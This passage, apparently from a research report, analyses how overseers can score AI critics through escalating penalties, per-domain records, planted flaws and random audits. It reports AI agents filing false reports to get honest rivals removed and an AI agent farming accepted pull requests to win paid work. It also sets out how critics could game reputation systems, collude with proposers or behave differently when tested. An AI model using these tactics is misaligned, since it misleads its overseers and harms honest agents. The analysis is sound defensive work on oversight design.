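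Ye and Steinhardt therefore made the penalty escalate. The first false report counts three times, the second six times, the third nine times, and so on. The total penalty grows with the square of the number of false reports, while each valid report still counts once, so no fixed mixture of valid and false reports can maintain a reputation indefinitely. A critic that files 300 reports and wants to stay at or above 2/3 throughout can include 100 false ones under the original rule, 42 under the triple penalty and 9 under the escalating one.

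### False reports against competitors

The study tested these rules in three simulated environments, each lasting 15 rounds. In the first, 16 to 64 marketing agents wrote social media posts and competed for the votes of 64 simulated users. In the second, pairs of chatbots answered the same request and five simulated users chose the better answer. In the third, 4 to 20 fishing agents shared a lake whose stock would collapse if they overfished. The agents had to follow rules adapted from Meta's advertising policies, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code for responsible fishing. Removed agents earned nothing more.

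Half the agents in each run were good and half were bad. Some bad agents used a model fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code, and their good counterparts used the same model fine-tuned on good advice and secure code. Other bad agents were given only a prompt. Some of these prompts told the agent to win at all costs, and the most explicit told it to use reports as a weapon.

At first, any report removed its target. The fine-tuned bad agents filed so many false reports that good marketing agents and chatbots disappeared almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, where overfishing also hurt the bad agents, they reported mostly real offenders. Prompted agents did not adapt this way. Even those told only to win filed false reports freely in the fishery, and most of the agents there were gone within three rounds.

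A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, behaved similarly, so the false reports did not depend on one model. They did not clearly increase with the number of competitors, but fine-tuning the model on 20,000 bad examples instead of 10,000 did increase them.

Like the marketing agents, a critic that competes with the proposer, or with other critics for the same work, gains when any rival is removed, even an honest one. An overseer can take away much of the motive to get rivals removed by ensuring that a critic gains nothing when a particular rival loses.

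### Five ways of handling a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared how well five mechanisms removed bad agents while sparing good ones. In the table, removing agents at random scores 1, and higher is better. The three middle columns are for fine-tuned bad agents, and the last column gives the lowest score across all 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent.

| Mechanism | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery | Lowest of 12 |
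|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive: every report removes its target | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked: a verifier must confirm the report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire: a rejected report removes the reporter | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| RepVote: the original Beta rule decides what to check | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote: the same, with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

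EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. When both removed bad agents at the same rate, the best mechanism removed half as many good agents as the naive one. It also needed less verification than Checked in eight combinations, because it ignored many reports from unreliable agents.

Backfire was the best mechanism in five of the six combinations where prompts encouraged abuse. It did worse than chance among the fine-tuned chatbots because it removed good agents for single mistakes. Backfire therefore suits an overseer who already knows that abuse is rampant. Under EscRepVote, by contrast, a false report reduces the reporter's influence but never gets the reporter removed.

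The evidence for this penalty is weaker. When the researchers varied the multiplier, a multiplier of 3 was best in six of nine combinations and 1 was never best. But they ran each only four times, and the other results followed no pattern. The verifier was also a very small model, so some reports recorded as false on the agents' records were probably true.

### Honest critics who make mistakes

An escalating penalty applies equally to mistakes and lies. The next table shows reputations after 90 checked reports. The honest critic from the running example, whose flags are right 61% of the time, has 55 valid reports and 35 false ones.

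| Share of reports that are valid | Original rule | Triple penalty | Escalating penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 61% (honest critic) | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| 33% | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

Escalation leaves the honest critic with almost as little influence as the launderer. It also penalizes critics for filing many reports. The reputation of a critic that is right 90% of the time falls from 0.38 after 90 reports to 0.06 after 900, while a critic that is right half the time and has filed only four reports has a reputation of 0.29. This problem has little time to appear in simulations of 15 rounds.

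Recovery is also difficult because only checked reports can improve the honest critic's record, and at a reputation of 0.03 it would have to report the same agent 23 times to trigger a check on its own. The overseer can prevent this by checking a random sample of reports from low-reputation critics. Letting old false reports expire would also help, although a patient abuser could wait for its own to expire.

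Another approach is to forgive the errors that an honest agent would make anyway. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated a marketplace where AI merchants wrote product listings and the platform saw only customers' complaints, some of them mistaken. A penalty for every complaint would wear down honest sellers, so they used

penalty = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

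Sellers are penalised for complaints above a threshold set slightly higher than the rate honest sellers receive, so honest sellers should lose almost nothing. The penalty also grows with the seller's reputation, at a rate set by a constant λ. With the λ of 3.6 that the team derived, the same excess of complaints brings a seller with a perfect reputation 4.6 times the penalty of a seller with none. The penalty is larger because buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less, so each lie produces fewer complaints. The same probably applies to an overseer who rarely checks a trusted critic.

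A critic could deliberately use up its allowance for false alarms. If the overseer forgives false alarms up to 39% of flags, a skilled critic with 70 correct flags and ten honest mistakes can add 35 deliberate false flags against rivals without penalty. Honest mistakes are likely to be spread across proposers, so the overseer should also check which proposers the false flags target.

### Starting again under a new name

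A critic with a bad record can abandon it if new identities are easy to create. Under the escalating rule, a critic with three false reports needs 36 valid ones to return to 2/3, while a new name starts there. Harsher penalties give critics more reason to start over. A critic can also reduce the penalty by spreading false reports over several names. Ten false reports count as 165 under one name, but as 30 in total if each of ten names makes one.

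The usual defence is to trust newcomers less. *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms*, by Friedman and Resnick, describes a convention in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from players with established reputations. This makes a new name worth less, but it also penalises honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation in a model where many players meet at random, can change identity and occasionally make mistakes.

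Under the Beta rule, the overseer could start newcomers as if they had filed one valid report and two false ones. They would begin with a reputation of 1/3 and need three valid reports to reach 2/3. But any critic below 1/3 would still gain by restarting under a new name, and escalation puts even the honest critic far below that. If penalties are harsh and critics can change names, the overseer therefore has to start newcomers near zero, where few of their reports would trigger a check.

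Low starting trust also does little to stop a critic that builds a good reputation in order to abuse it once. After 500 valid reports, a critic's reputation is 0.998. Under the escalating rule, one false report lowers it only to 0.992, even if that report destroyed a rival's best project.

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent's choice between staying honest and cheating. A better reputation brings in more future business, but it also lets the agent take more if it cheats. Suppose an agent handles 100 units of business per period, keeps 3 as its fee, and values each period's income at 95% of the previous period's. Staying honest is worth 3/0.05 = 60 units. If the agent could instead take all 100 and disappear, it would do better by cheating, and doubling its business would double the advantage of cheating. With a fee of 10, honesty would be worth 200,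 and a better reputation would make the agent more reliable.

A deposit can make cheating less profitable than honesty. If the first agent forfeits 80 units when it cheats, cheating brings in only 20. But locking up the deposit has a cost. At 1% per period, honesty is worth 44 units, so the agent stays honest. At 3% it is worth only 12, and the agent would cheat again. Gatta and colleagues therefore suggest paying a return on deposits or taking them in assets with few other uses. They also show that, other things equal, sending a cheat back to the start deters more than letting it keep part of its record. For critics, that punishment should apply only to proven abuse, not to ordinary false alarms.

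### Feedback from fake identities

In systems that compute reputation from other parties' ratings, anyone who controls many identities can supply their own ratings. ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries where anyone can register an AI agent or leave feedback about one. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined about 173,000 registrations and 155,000 feedback records on three blockchains, from the standard's launch in January 2026 to mid-May.

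The registry stops an agent's owner or authorised operator from rating it, but an owner can get around this by opening another account. The median cost of a feedback record was between 0.3 and 5.5 US cents. To find coordinated reviewers, researchers traced each account's first funds and flagged groups of accounts with a common funding source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
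| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

On two of the three chains, removing the suspect feedback left most rated agents with no reputation. Shared funding does not prove shared control, so some flagged reviewers may be independent. But the largest groups rated long series of agents with the same few scores and labels, which looks automated. At least 98.7% of feedback on each chain had no link to a payment or a task.

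The registry's built-in summary is a plain average of ratings that can take almost any value. Its most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. A median would resist one extreme rating, but it fails when coordinated reviewers supply more than half the feedback, as they appear to on two of these chains. Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring evidence of a real interaction and capping the influence of each person or organisation instead of each account. For the same reason, an overseer should not let a critic's reputation depend on ratings from proposers that the critic's operator could have created.

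### Earning trust on easy work and spending it on hard work

A critic can also build an honest record on the wrong kind of work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. People have tried cruder versions on GitHub. In *Reputation Farming Using Closed Github Issues / PRs*, Pursell (2024) relayed maintainers' reports of accounts that commented on or approved issues and pull requests that were already closed.

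Apostol's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* reports that an AI agent called Kai Gritun proposed more than 100 code changes in two weeks. It got some accepted by major projects and cited them when it emailed maintainers to ask for paid work. The accepted changes were real work, but they are weak evidence that the agent could, for example, audit a payment system.

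The natural answer is to keep a separate record for each domain. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, tested this on published results from 14 agents that carried out tasks in everyday apps. Choosing the best agent for each app, instead of the best overall, raised the average score from 0.743 to 0.784. On a harder set of tasks, the gain was only 0.010. Splitting the record also leaves less evidence in each domain. If the honest critic's 115 flags fall evenly into ten domains, the margin of error on its precision grows from about 9 percentage points overall to 28 in each domain.

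Systems can fill the gaps by borrowing evidence from related skills. Suppose an agent has completed B note-taking tasks with an average score of s, has never tried a phone task, and the system gives note-taking evidence a weight w when it estimates phone skill. The estimate is

(w × B × s) / (w × B) = s

The weight and the number of tasks cancel out of the estimate, so one perfect note-taking task gives the agent a perfect estimated score for phone tasks. In Xia and Wang's test, the system then sent the phone tasks to an agent with no ability to do them, and performance fell by 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. Limiting the number of easy tasks that count, or their weight, cannot prevent this.

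Refusing to borrow for an agent with no direct evidence did prevent the attack. An attacker could get around this by deliberately failing one phone task, but it then needed 64 note-taking tasks to win the work. After two or more failures, 64 were not enough. Starting every estimate low would also help. With the cautious version of the Beta rule and a weight of 0.1, one perfect note-taking task would raise the phone estimate only from 0.33 to 0.35.

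Keeping a separate record for each domain gives critics two new ways to game their reputations. If every domain starts at 2/3, a critic with a bad record in one domain can move to another, so the starting value should be lower for critics that have abused reports elsewhere. If critics label their own flags, they will file doubtful ones under whichever domain suits their record, so the overseer should assign the labels.

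The overseer also needs to divide domains by stakes. Under the triple penalty, six valid flags offset one false flag, and a critic can easily find six typing errors. If the overseer weights each flag by its stakes, the critic needs 300 typing errors to offset a false flag on a design with 50 times the stakes of a typing error.

### Tying the record to the model and its operator

Most of these tricks work less well when the overseer knows who is behind a critic. Gatta and colleagues distinguish an identity in a protocol from an economically accountable person or company, and ERC-8004 records only the protocol identity. That identity can also be transferred, so a buyer could acquire an agent along with its good feedback.

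An overseer that runs its own critics can identify the exact model, instructions and tools behind each flag, but it still has to decide when a changed critic counts as a new one. If the record is attached to the exact version, a trivial update erases it, but if it is attached to the name, an operator can earn trust with a strong model and then substitute a cheaper one.

Keeping one record for each version of a critic and another for its operator solves much of this. The version's record would measure skill, and each new version would inherit only part of its predecessor's. The operator's record would cover deliberate abuse by any of its critics, whatever their names. This protects an honest critic from being treated as an abuser for ordinary mistakes, but someone must be able to distinguish mistakes from abuse. It also favours large operators with long histories.

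Newcomers need a way to earn trust before they have any. Chishti and colleagues suggest higher deposits, restricted trial work or demonstration tasks, and note that nobody has yet established the right balance. *Intelligent AI Delegation* would cap the value of what low-trust agents handle and require oversight. Planted flaws work well for new critics because the overseer can immediately tell whether the resulting flags are correct. A newcomer as skilled as the honest critic, with a starting score of 1/3, would reach about 0.54 after ten checked flags under the original Beta rule, but would be at about 0.18 and falling under the escalating rule.

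## Can concern for reputation distort an honest critic?

A critic that doesn't intend to cheat can still give worse reviews to protect its reputation. Suppose it has just flagged several proposals in a row and sees a fault in the next one. Another flag might convince the overseer that it flags everything, so it approves the proposal to keep its later flags credible. Economists' models of human advisers in this position predict too few warnings under some conditions and too many under others.

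### The honest mechanic

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) shows that an expert's wish to look honest can make her work worthless. In the model, which Wolitzky (2024) sets out in *Reputation in Markets*, a car mechanic serves a series of customers who each come at most once. Every car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. The right repair is worth u to the customer. The wrong one leaves the customer worse off by w, which is larger than u, so nobody would pay for a repair chosen at random. An honest mechanic wants what the customer wants, while a dishonest one replaces every engine. Customers can see which repairs the mechanic made in the past, but not whether the cars needed them.

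Suppose u is 1, w is 2, and customers start with a 1% suspicion that the mechanic is dishonest. An honest mechanic replaces half the engines, so each replacement doubles the odds that she is dishonest, while a single tune-up proves that she isn't. Even if customers expect an honest mechanic to make the right repair, they stay away once the chance of dishonesty exceeds two-thirds. That takes eight replacements in a row, and an honest mechanic has a 1 in 256 chance of replacing the engines in all of her first eight cars.

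Say an honest mechanic has replaced seven engines in a row and the eighth car needs one too. If she replaces it, she loses all her future customers. If she does a tune-up instead, she harms this customer but proves that she is honest, so she does the tune-up if she cares enough about future business. The eighth customer can foresee that an honest mechanic would do a tune-up and a dishonest one would replace the engine, whatever the car needed, so he stays at home. Seven replacements are therefore enough to end her business, which puts her in the same position with the seventh car. The same reasoning applies to each earlier car, back to the first, so nobody ever hires her.

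The mechanic prefers the needless tune-up if she values each period's income at least (u + w)/(2u + w) times as much as the previous period's. That fraction is 75% here. The complete collapse also requires that customers always hire a mechanic they know to be honest. Without that assumption, she may get some work, but her average payoff shrinks towards zero as she becomes more patient.

### Conditions for the collapse

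Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, worked out which features of the story matter:

- Customers can stay away, and later customers then learn nothing about the expert.
- Any conduct good enough to attract customers sometimes produces a bad signal, meaning one that dishonest experts produce more often.
- The expert can make bad signals rarer by doing something that harms the customer, like the needless tune-up.
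- Dishonest experts exist, and experts who stay honest whatever it does to their reputation are not too common.
- The expert is patient, and nothing customers can do to her is worse than staying away.

With the numbers above, customers would always come if more than a third of mechanics were unconditionally honest. When unconditionally honest and dishonest mechanics are both rare, the honest ones must vastly outnumber the dishonest ones to prevent the collapse. A mechanic can also prevent it by handing over enough money to make even a random repair worth having, provided dishonest mechanics never do so, because the gift then proves her honesty.

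Letting customers see whether the repair worked may not prevent the collapse. Suppose an honest mechanic misdiagnoses 10% of cars. She replaces the engine and fixes the car 45% of the time, while a dishonest mechanic does so 50% of the time. Even a successful replacement therefore counts slightly against her. Ely and colleagues proved that the collapse persists for a sufficiently patient mechanic unless the information about results is perfectly accurate.

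### Advisers who avoid looking biased

An adviser can lose standing for being right even when everyone later learns the truth. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, gives the example of a journal editor who relies on a referee. An honest referee wants the editor to reward good papers, but a biased one wants this paper published whatever its quality. Suppose good and bad papers are equally common, 80% of referees are honest, their judgement is right 75% of the time, and biased referees always recommend acceptance. After the paper's quality becomes known, the editor's estimate of the chance that the referee is honest moves from 80% to:

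| Referee's advice | Paper turns out good | Paper turns out bad |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 75% | 50% |
| Reject | 100% | 100% |

An honest referee loses reputation by correctly recommending a good paper and gains it by wrongly rejecting one. Biased referees may sometimes recommend rejection to protect their own reputations, which makes these gains and losses smaller but doesn't reverse them.

Concern for reputation can distort the advice of even an honest critic who isn't vain. In Morris's model, an honest adviser cares about her reputation only because she wants the decision-maker to listen next time. If later decisions matter enough compared with the present one, her current advice conveys no information. But concern for reputation also makes biased advisers behave better and helps the decision-maker learn who is biased. These benefits can be larger or smaller than the loss of honest advice,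 depending on the model's parameters.

The result depends on everyone knowing which way a bad adviser would lean. If biased advisers are equally likely to lean either way and there are only two possible reports, honest reporting is still possible. It is also possible if the adviser can later prove what she saw. Morris also assumes that the decision-maker cannot promise in advance to reward accurate advice, though an overseer of AI critics usually can.

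### Experts who say what the audience expects

Experts may distort their advice even when nobody suspects them of bias. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) modeled experts who want to look well informed to an observer, who judges their ability by comparing each report with what happened. In the simplest case, with two possible states and two signals, the expert reports honestly only if the initial probability of the more likely state is no higher than the expert's average accuracy.

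Suppose 90% of bridges are sound and an inspector's impression is right 80% of the time for both sound and unsound bridges. When the inspector suspects a bridge, the chance that it is unsound rises from 10% to 31%. The inspector is still more likely to look right by calling it sound, so an inspector concerned about reputation withholds the warning. The resulting report resembles the base-rate forecast described earlier, except that this inspector examined the bridge and hid the finding.

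With finer signals, an expert cannot honestly report everything it knows except in special cases. In the paper's main examples, experts lean towards what the audience already believes, because an extreme prediction looks like the product of bad information. In *Professional Advice* (1999), Ottaviani and Sørensen concluded that such an expert can credibly convey the direction of its information but not the strength. The pressure can also reverse, because abler experts tend to hold more extreme beliefs. If the audience takes stated beliefs at face value, experts who know their own ability want to exaggerate.

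This is consistent with the earlier finding that a critic gains nothing by misreporting under a proper scoring rule, because the observer in these models follows no fixed rule and instead considers what each report reveals about the expert. An overseer can remove the incentive to misreport by fixing a proper score in advance and using only that score to decide the critic's future, but the incentive returns if the overseer also judges how able the critic seems.

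### When only the risky option gets tested

*Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) considers an expert who recommends either a safe option or a risky one, such as a standard treatment or an innovative operation. The safe option reveals nothing about the expert, so her reputation doesn't change. If somebody tries the risky option, everyone sees whether it worked.

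Let p be the expert's confidence that the risky option will succeed. She recommends it when

p × (gain + bonus) > (1 − p) × loss

where the gain and loss are the changes in her reputational payoff after a success and a failure, and the bonus is an extra reward for success. Solving for p gives the cutoff:

cutoff = loss / (gain + bonus + loss)

Suppose a critic's reputation gains 0.1 if her criticism is right and loses 0.3 if it is wrong. With no bonus, she needs to be 75% confident before criticizing. A bonus of 0.2 for being right lowers that cutoff to 50%. Caring more about reputation scales the gain and the loss equally, so it has no effect when there is no bonus. But if the bonus stays at 0.2, doubling the gain and loss raises the cutoff from 50% to 60%.

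Lukyanov and Vlasova argue that respected experts are often the most cautious because they have more reputation to lose. If a respected expert would gain only 0.05 from success and lose 0.45 from failure, she should take the risk only when her chance of success is above 90%. This pattern holds only where failure becomes more damaging, relative to the reward for success, as reputation rises. Where the reward grows faster, respected experts take more risks.

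The formula treats the gain and loss as fixed, but in practice they depend on how much caution observers expect from the expert. An expert with a cutoff of 75% will succeed more than 75% of the time. Observers who know this will give less credit for a success and more blame for a failure, which pushes the cutoff up again. The formula is therefore most reliable when someone sets the gain and loss beforehand, as an overseer can do for a critic.

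### Too few objections or too many

None of these papers is about AI critics, so applying them to review is an inference. The critic that flags everything corresponds to the mechanic who replaces every engine. In the running example, the honest critic flags 11.5% of proposals, so if the overseer sees only verdicts, each flag multiplies the odds that the critic is indiscriminate by 8.7. Starting from a 1% suspicion, three flags in a row raise it to 87%. An honest critic that has already raised two has a strong reason to approve the next proposal, faulty or not. (A real over-flagging critic would approve some proposals, so suspicion would build more slowly and one approval would not remove it.)

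Checking whether flags are correct removes most of this pressure. The honest critic raises correct flags on 7% of proposals and the indiscriminate one on 10%, so a correct flag multiplies the odds that a critic is indiscriminate by only 1.4, while a false alarm multiplies them by 20. A correct flag still hurts the critic's reputation somewhat, as with the successful engine replacement.

The prediction reverses if a flag stops the plan for good. Approval is then riskier than objecting, because an approved plan may fail visibly, while nobody learns whether a stopped plan would have worked (the selective labels problem from earlier). With a gain of 0.1 and a loss of 0.3, the critic approves only plans that it considers at least 75% likely to be sound. That wouldn't change the honest critic's behaviour in the running example, where the 885 proposals it approves are each 96.6% likely to be sound.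 But a highly respected critic might gain 0.01 from a success and lose 0.5 from a failure, which would raise its cutoff to 98% and lead it to object to all 1,000 proposals.

Which way an honest critic leans therefore depends on what the overseer suspects and what the overseer gets to see:

| Review process | Verdict that endangers reputation | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer fears critics that flag everything | Objection | Too few objections |
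| The overseer fears critics that approve everything | Approval | Too many objections |
| Objections trigger a check, but approvals rarely get one | Objection | Too few objections |
| Objections stop the plan, and approved plans reveal their faults | Approval | Too many objections |

The second row matters because collusion leads critics to approve work blindly. If an overseer publicly looks for colluding critics, honest ones may object to sound work to avoid suspicion.

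Opposite pressures can also act together. Suppose flags stop plans, but each flag also costs the critic c in reputation because it looks indiscriminate. The critic then approves a plan when its confidence that the plan is sound exceeds

(loss − c) / (gain + loss)

With a gain of 0.1 and a loss of 0.3, this cutoff is 75% when c is zero, 50% when c is 0.1 and 25% when c is 0.2. The two distortions could cancel out, but nothing in the review process ensures that the suspicion is the right size for that. An overseer who sees a critic object at a reasonable rate can't conclude that both pressures are absent.

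### Does a trained critic care about its future?

The mechanic does a bad repair today to get business tomorrow. A mechanic who gave no weight to future business would always make the right repair. If developers train a critic on each review separately, it may likewise have no reason to protect its future reputation. It could develop something like concern for the future if developers trained it on rewards added up over many reviews, with its reputation carried from one to the next.

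In the model of safe and risky advice, the expert makes a single decision and cares only about her reputation immediately afterwards. A developer who rewarded a critic for each rise in its reputation score would create the same incentive, even without training it across reviews.

Selection across many reviews could also produce the mechanic's behaviour in critics that never look ahead. Suppose an overseer drops any critic that raises three flags in a row. Over 1,000 proposals, the overseer would drop about 74% of critics like the honest one, if faults are scattered at random. A critic that always approves after two consecutive flags would survive. This habit would suppress only one or two flags per 1,000 proposals at the usual base rate. It would suppress about 11 if a sloppy proposer made 300 faulty proposals in 1,000, and most of those flags would have been correct.

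Other parts of the analogy are weaker. The mechanic's business collapses because every customer predicts what she will do and stays away. An overseer might instead take each approval at face value, and so keep using the critic and miss faults. The theory also assumes that the expert calculates how each report will affect her reputation. A critic that doesn't know its record can't do that, though training could still make it generally reluctant to object.

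Developers can test for concern about reputation by showing a critic the same proposal with different invented histories, such as one with no recent flags and one with ten in a row, and comparing its verdicts. A difference could also reflect reasonable suspicion, because ten confirmed faults from the same proposer are a good reason to doubt the next proposal. Using histories about unrelated proposers would avoid most of this ambiguity.

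A mechanic cannot prove she would stay honest after seven engine replacements, but developers can freeze an AI critic and test whether it stays honest after a long run of flags. A critic that passes resembles the unconditionally honest mechanics whose presence keeps customers coming. The test is useful only if the critic behaves the same way when it isn't being tested.

### Remedies from the theory

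Ely and Välimäki showed that the losses can be avoided when all parties have long-run objectives. A one-time customer has no reason to risk a bad repair so that later customers can learn about the mechanic. But an overseer who expects to use a critic for thousands of reviews benefits from what it learns, so it can keep listening after a suspicious run of flags and spend effort checking them.

Taking a long view doesn't always prevent concern for reputation from causing harm. Deb, Mitchell and Pai (2022), in *(Bad) reputation in relational contracting*, studied a client and an expert who deal with each other repeatedly. Only an able expert can produce a success, so a success proves ability. Able experts sometimes have good ideas, which always succeed, and sometimes doubtful ones, which may fail. They try the doubtful ones too, to prove their ability. If those failures would harm the client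 too much, the client never hires the expert. This can happen even when the client is almost certain that the expert is able.

The result assumes that an expert who succeeds will get more work. If both sides expect the relationship to end after a success, the expert has less to prove, and hiring can become worthwhile again. Deb and colleagues use this to argue that term limits can improve politicians' decisions. By the same reasoning, a new critic that can earn trust only through confirmed faults may raise doubtful objections, and a fixed term would weaken that incentive. But the overseer would have to retire good critics along with bad ones, so letting new critics earn trust by finding planted flaws seems less wasteful.

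Bonuses for success change the expert's cutoff more directly. To get a chosen cutoff, the overseer sets

bonus = loss / cutoff − gain − loss

If the gain is 0.1 and the loss is 0.3, a cutoff of 60% requires a bonus of 0.1. The overseer has to attach the bonus to the verdict that critics are avoiding. If critics object too rarely because only objections get checked, the overseer should reward confirmed faults. If they object too often because objections stop plans, the overseer should reward approved plans that succeed, since a bonus for objections would make critics object even more.

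Rewarding successful approvals discourages needless objections, but it also leaves the critic with little reason to read the proposals. In the running example, with a gain of 0.1 and a loss of 0.3, the honest critic earns 76.5 from its 885 approvals, while a critic that approves all 1,000 proposals earns 60. Adding a bonus of 0.2 for each successful approval raises these totals to 247.5 and 240.

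An overseer could also limit how much a critic's reputation affects whether its advice is followed. In Lukyanov and Vlasova's model, such a limit does not change what experts recommend. If an organisation tries risky advice half as often, the expected gain and the expected loss both halve, so an expert who needed 75% confidence to recommend a risk still needs 75%. The organisation takes fewer risks, but it also learns about its experts more slowly.

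Lowering reputational stakes works better when the critic has another reason to get the current decision right. With a fixed bonus of 0.2, halving both the gain and the loss lowers the cutoff from 50% to 37.5%. In Morris's model, an honest adviser also speaks more freely when future influence matters less than the current decision. But biased advisers then have less reason to hold back, so an overseer who lowers the stakes needs another way to catch them.

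## Which scoring designs resist several strategies at once?

Most of the remedies so far address one strategy each. A penalty for false alarms discourages flagging everything, a reward for evidence discourages blind approval, and an escalating penalty stops a critic from hiding false reports among true ones. A critic that loses one way of raising its score may still find another, so an overseer also needs measurements that the critic can barely influence. The overseer can get these by planting flaws, auditing items at random, or comparing critics' reports.

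### Planted flaws

To measure recall, an overseer has to know which faults were there to find. The simplest way is to insert some:

1. Insert a fault into a proposal and record where it is.
2. Mix the altered proposal with ordinary ones, so that the critic cannot tell them apart.
3. Count the flaw as found only if the critic flags that particular fault.
4. Remove the flaw before anyone acts on the proposal.

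Scoring critics on flaws the overseer has planted counters two strategies. A critic that approves everything unread finds none of the flaws, and choosing easily settled claims doesn't help because the overseer decides what to plant and already knows the answer. A critic that finds 28 of 40 planted flaws has a recall of 70% on them, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

Many airports use this method in the form of threat image projection, which inserts stored images of bombs, guns and knives into X-rays of real luggage. Under European Union rules, many airports retrain screeners who find too few of them, and those screeners must pass a test before they resume work. People become less inclined to report threats that almost never appear, so the projected threats also keep screeners alert.

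The method works only if planted threats look like real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images from their own airport. About 34% of the images contained a visible artefact or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats projected into bags. The average hit rate at the airport was 88%, but if screeners caught every unrealistic threat, their hit rate on the rest would be 82%. An AI critic could likewise learn to recognise signs of the overseer's editing instead of looking for faults.

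Whoever runs the tests can also get flattering results. The US Transportation Security Administration uses role players to test its screeners covertly. In *Aviation Security* (2016), Grover, of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, told the US Senate that an independent contractor's tests suggested the agency's own results overstated how well screeners did. The agency was still looking for the cause. GAO also found that airports had failed to submit projected-image results to the national database in each year it examined.

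Companies that pay people for small online tasks plant "gold questions" with known answers. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) warns that a small pool leads to repeated questions, which workers notice and flag. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) notes that workers can also collude to defeat gold questions. Critics that keep a memory, or that train on old reviews, could likewise recognize reused flaws, so the overseer needs new ones. One rule of thumb for crowd work sets the number of gold questions at the square root of the number of answers. For 1,000 proposals, that means about 32 planted flaws, which would measure a recall of 70% to within about 16 percentage points.

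### Planted flaws in AI review

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Combined, the systems found 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the paper had reported all its measures. Litvak's first set of errors was too easy to reveal differences between the systems, so Litvak made it harder by deleting text as well as altering it.

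Recall on planted flaws does not account for false alarms. Litvak did not measure them, and systems that found more errors generally made more comments. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments in its best run, while the weakest tool made 125. An overseer therefore also has to check whether ordinary flags are correct. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used both methods to test an AI system that looks for mistakes in research papers. People reviewed every issue it flagged to measure precision, and the team injected 90 mistakes into 15 copies of papers to measure recall.

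Measured recall also depends on which model plants the flaws. In *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of 713 errors that AI models inserted into papers, errors from GPT-5 were generally harder to find than errors from Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) warns that models may plant the kinds of error that other models find most easily, which would make recall look too high. Its manual audit also found that only 82.5% of a sample of planted errors were real, so a critic that flagged all the real errors and none of the others would score a recall of 82.5% on that sample.

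Every review system tested in *Beyond Imitation* (2026) did worse on real mistakes than on planted contradictions. This is the most direct evidence that tests with planted flaws overstate how well critics find real ones. Scores from these tests are therefore better for comparing critics, or for detecting that one has stopped reading, than for estimating how many real flaws a critic misses.

### Random audits

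Random audits can estimate how many real faults a critic misses. The overseer picks proposals at random, whether or not the critic flagged them, and has someone check them independently. An auditor who examines a proposal's design can judge whether a flag was correct, even if the flag stopped the proposal from being carried out. If the critic commits to its verdicts before the proposals are picked, it can't steer audits towards the claims it expects to be upheld.

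Suppose every proposal has a 5% chance of an audit. The overseer counts each fault that an audit finds as 1/0.05 = 20 faults, and counts every unaudited proposal as zero. A faulty proposal contributes 20 with a probability of 5% and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is

0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 0 = 1

The estimate therefore averages 100 in the running example, which has 100 faulty proposals. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. It works for any quantity that an audit can reveal, including misses, false alarms and Brier scores:

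estimated total = Σ (zᵢ / εᵢ) × Fᵢ

Here Fᵢ is the quantity for item i, εᵢ is the probability that the item is audited, and zᵢ is 1 if it is audited and 0 if not.

The estimate is right on average, but any single estimate can be far off. Each faulty proposal adds 1/ε − 1 to the variance of the estimated number of faults, or 19 at a 5% audit rate. The table gives the typical error (one standard deviation) in estimating the 100 faults in all proposals and the 30 that the honest critic missed.

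| Audit rate | Weight | Audits per 1,000 proposals | Typical error, 100 faults | Typical error, 30 misses | Chance of finding no misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 50 | 44 | 24 | 21% |
| 10% | 10 | 100 | 30 | 16 | 4% |
| 20% | 5 | 200 | 20 | 11 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 2 | 500 | 10 | 5 | almost 0 |

At a 5% audit rate, an honest critic has a 21% chance of appearing to have missed nothing. If an audit finds one of its misses, that miss counts as 20.

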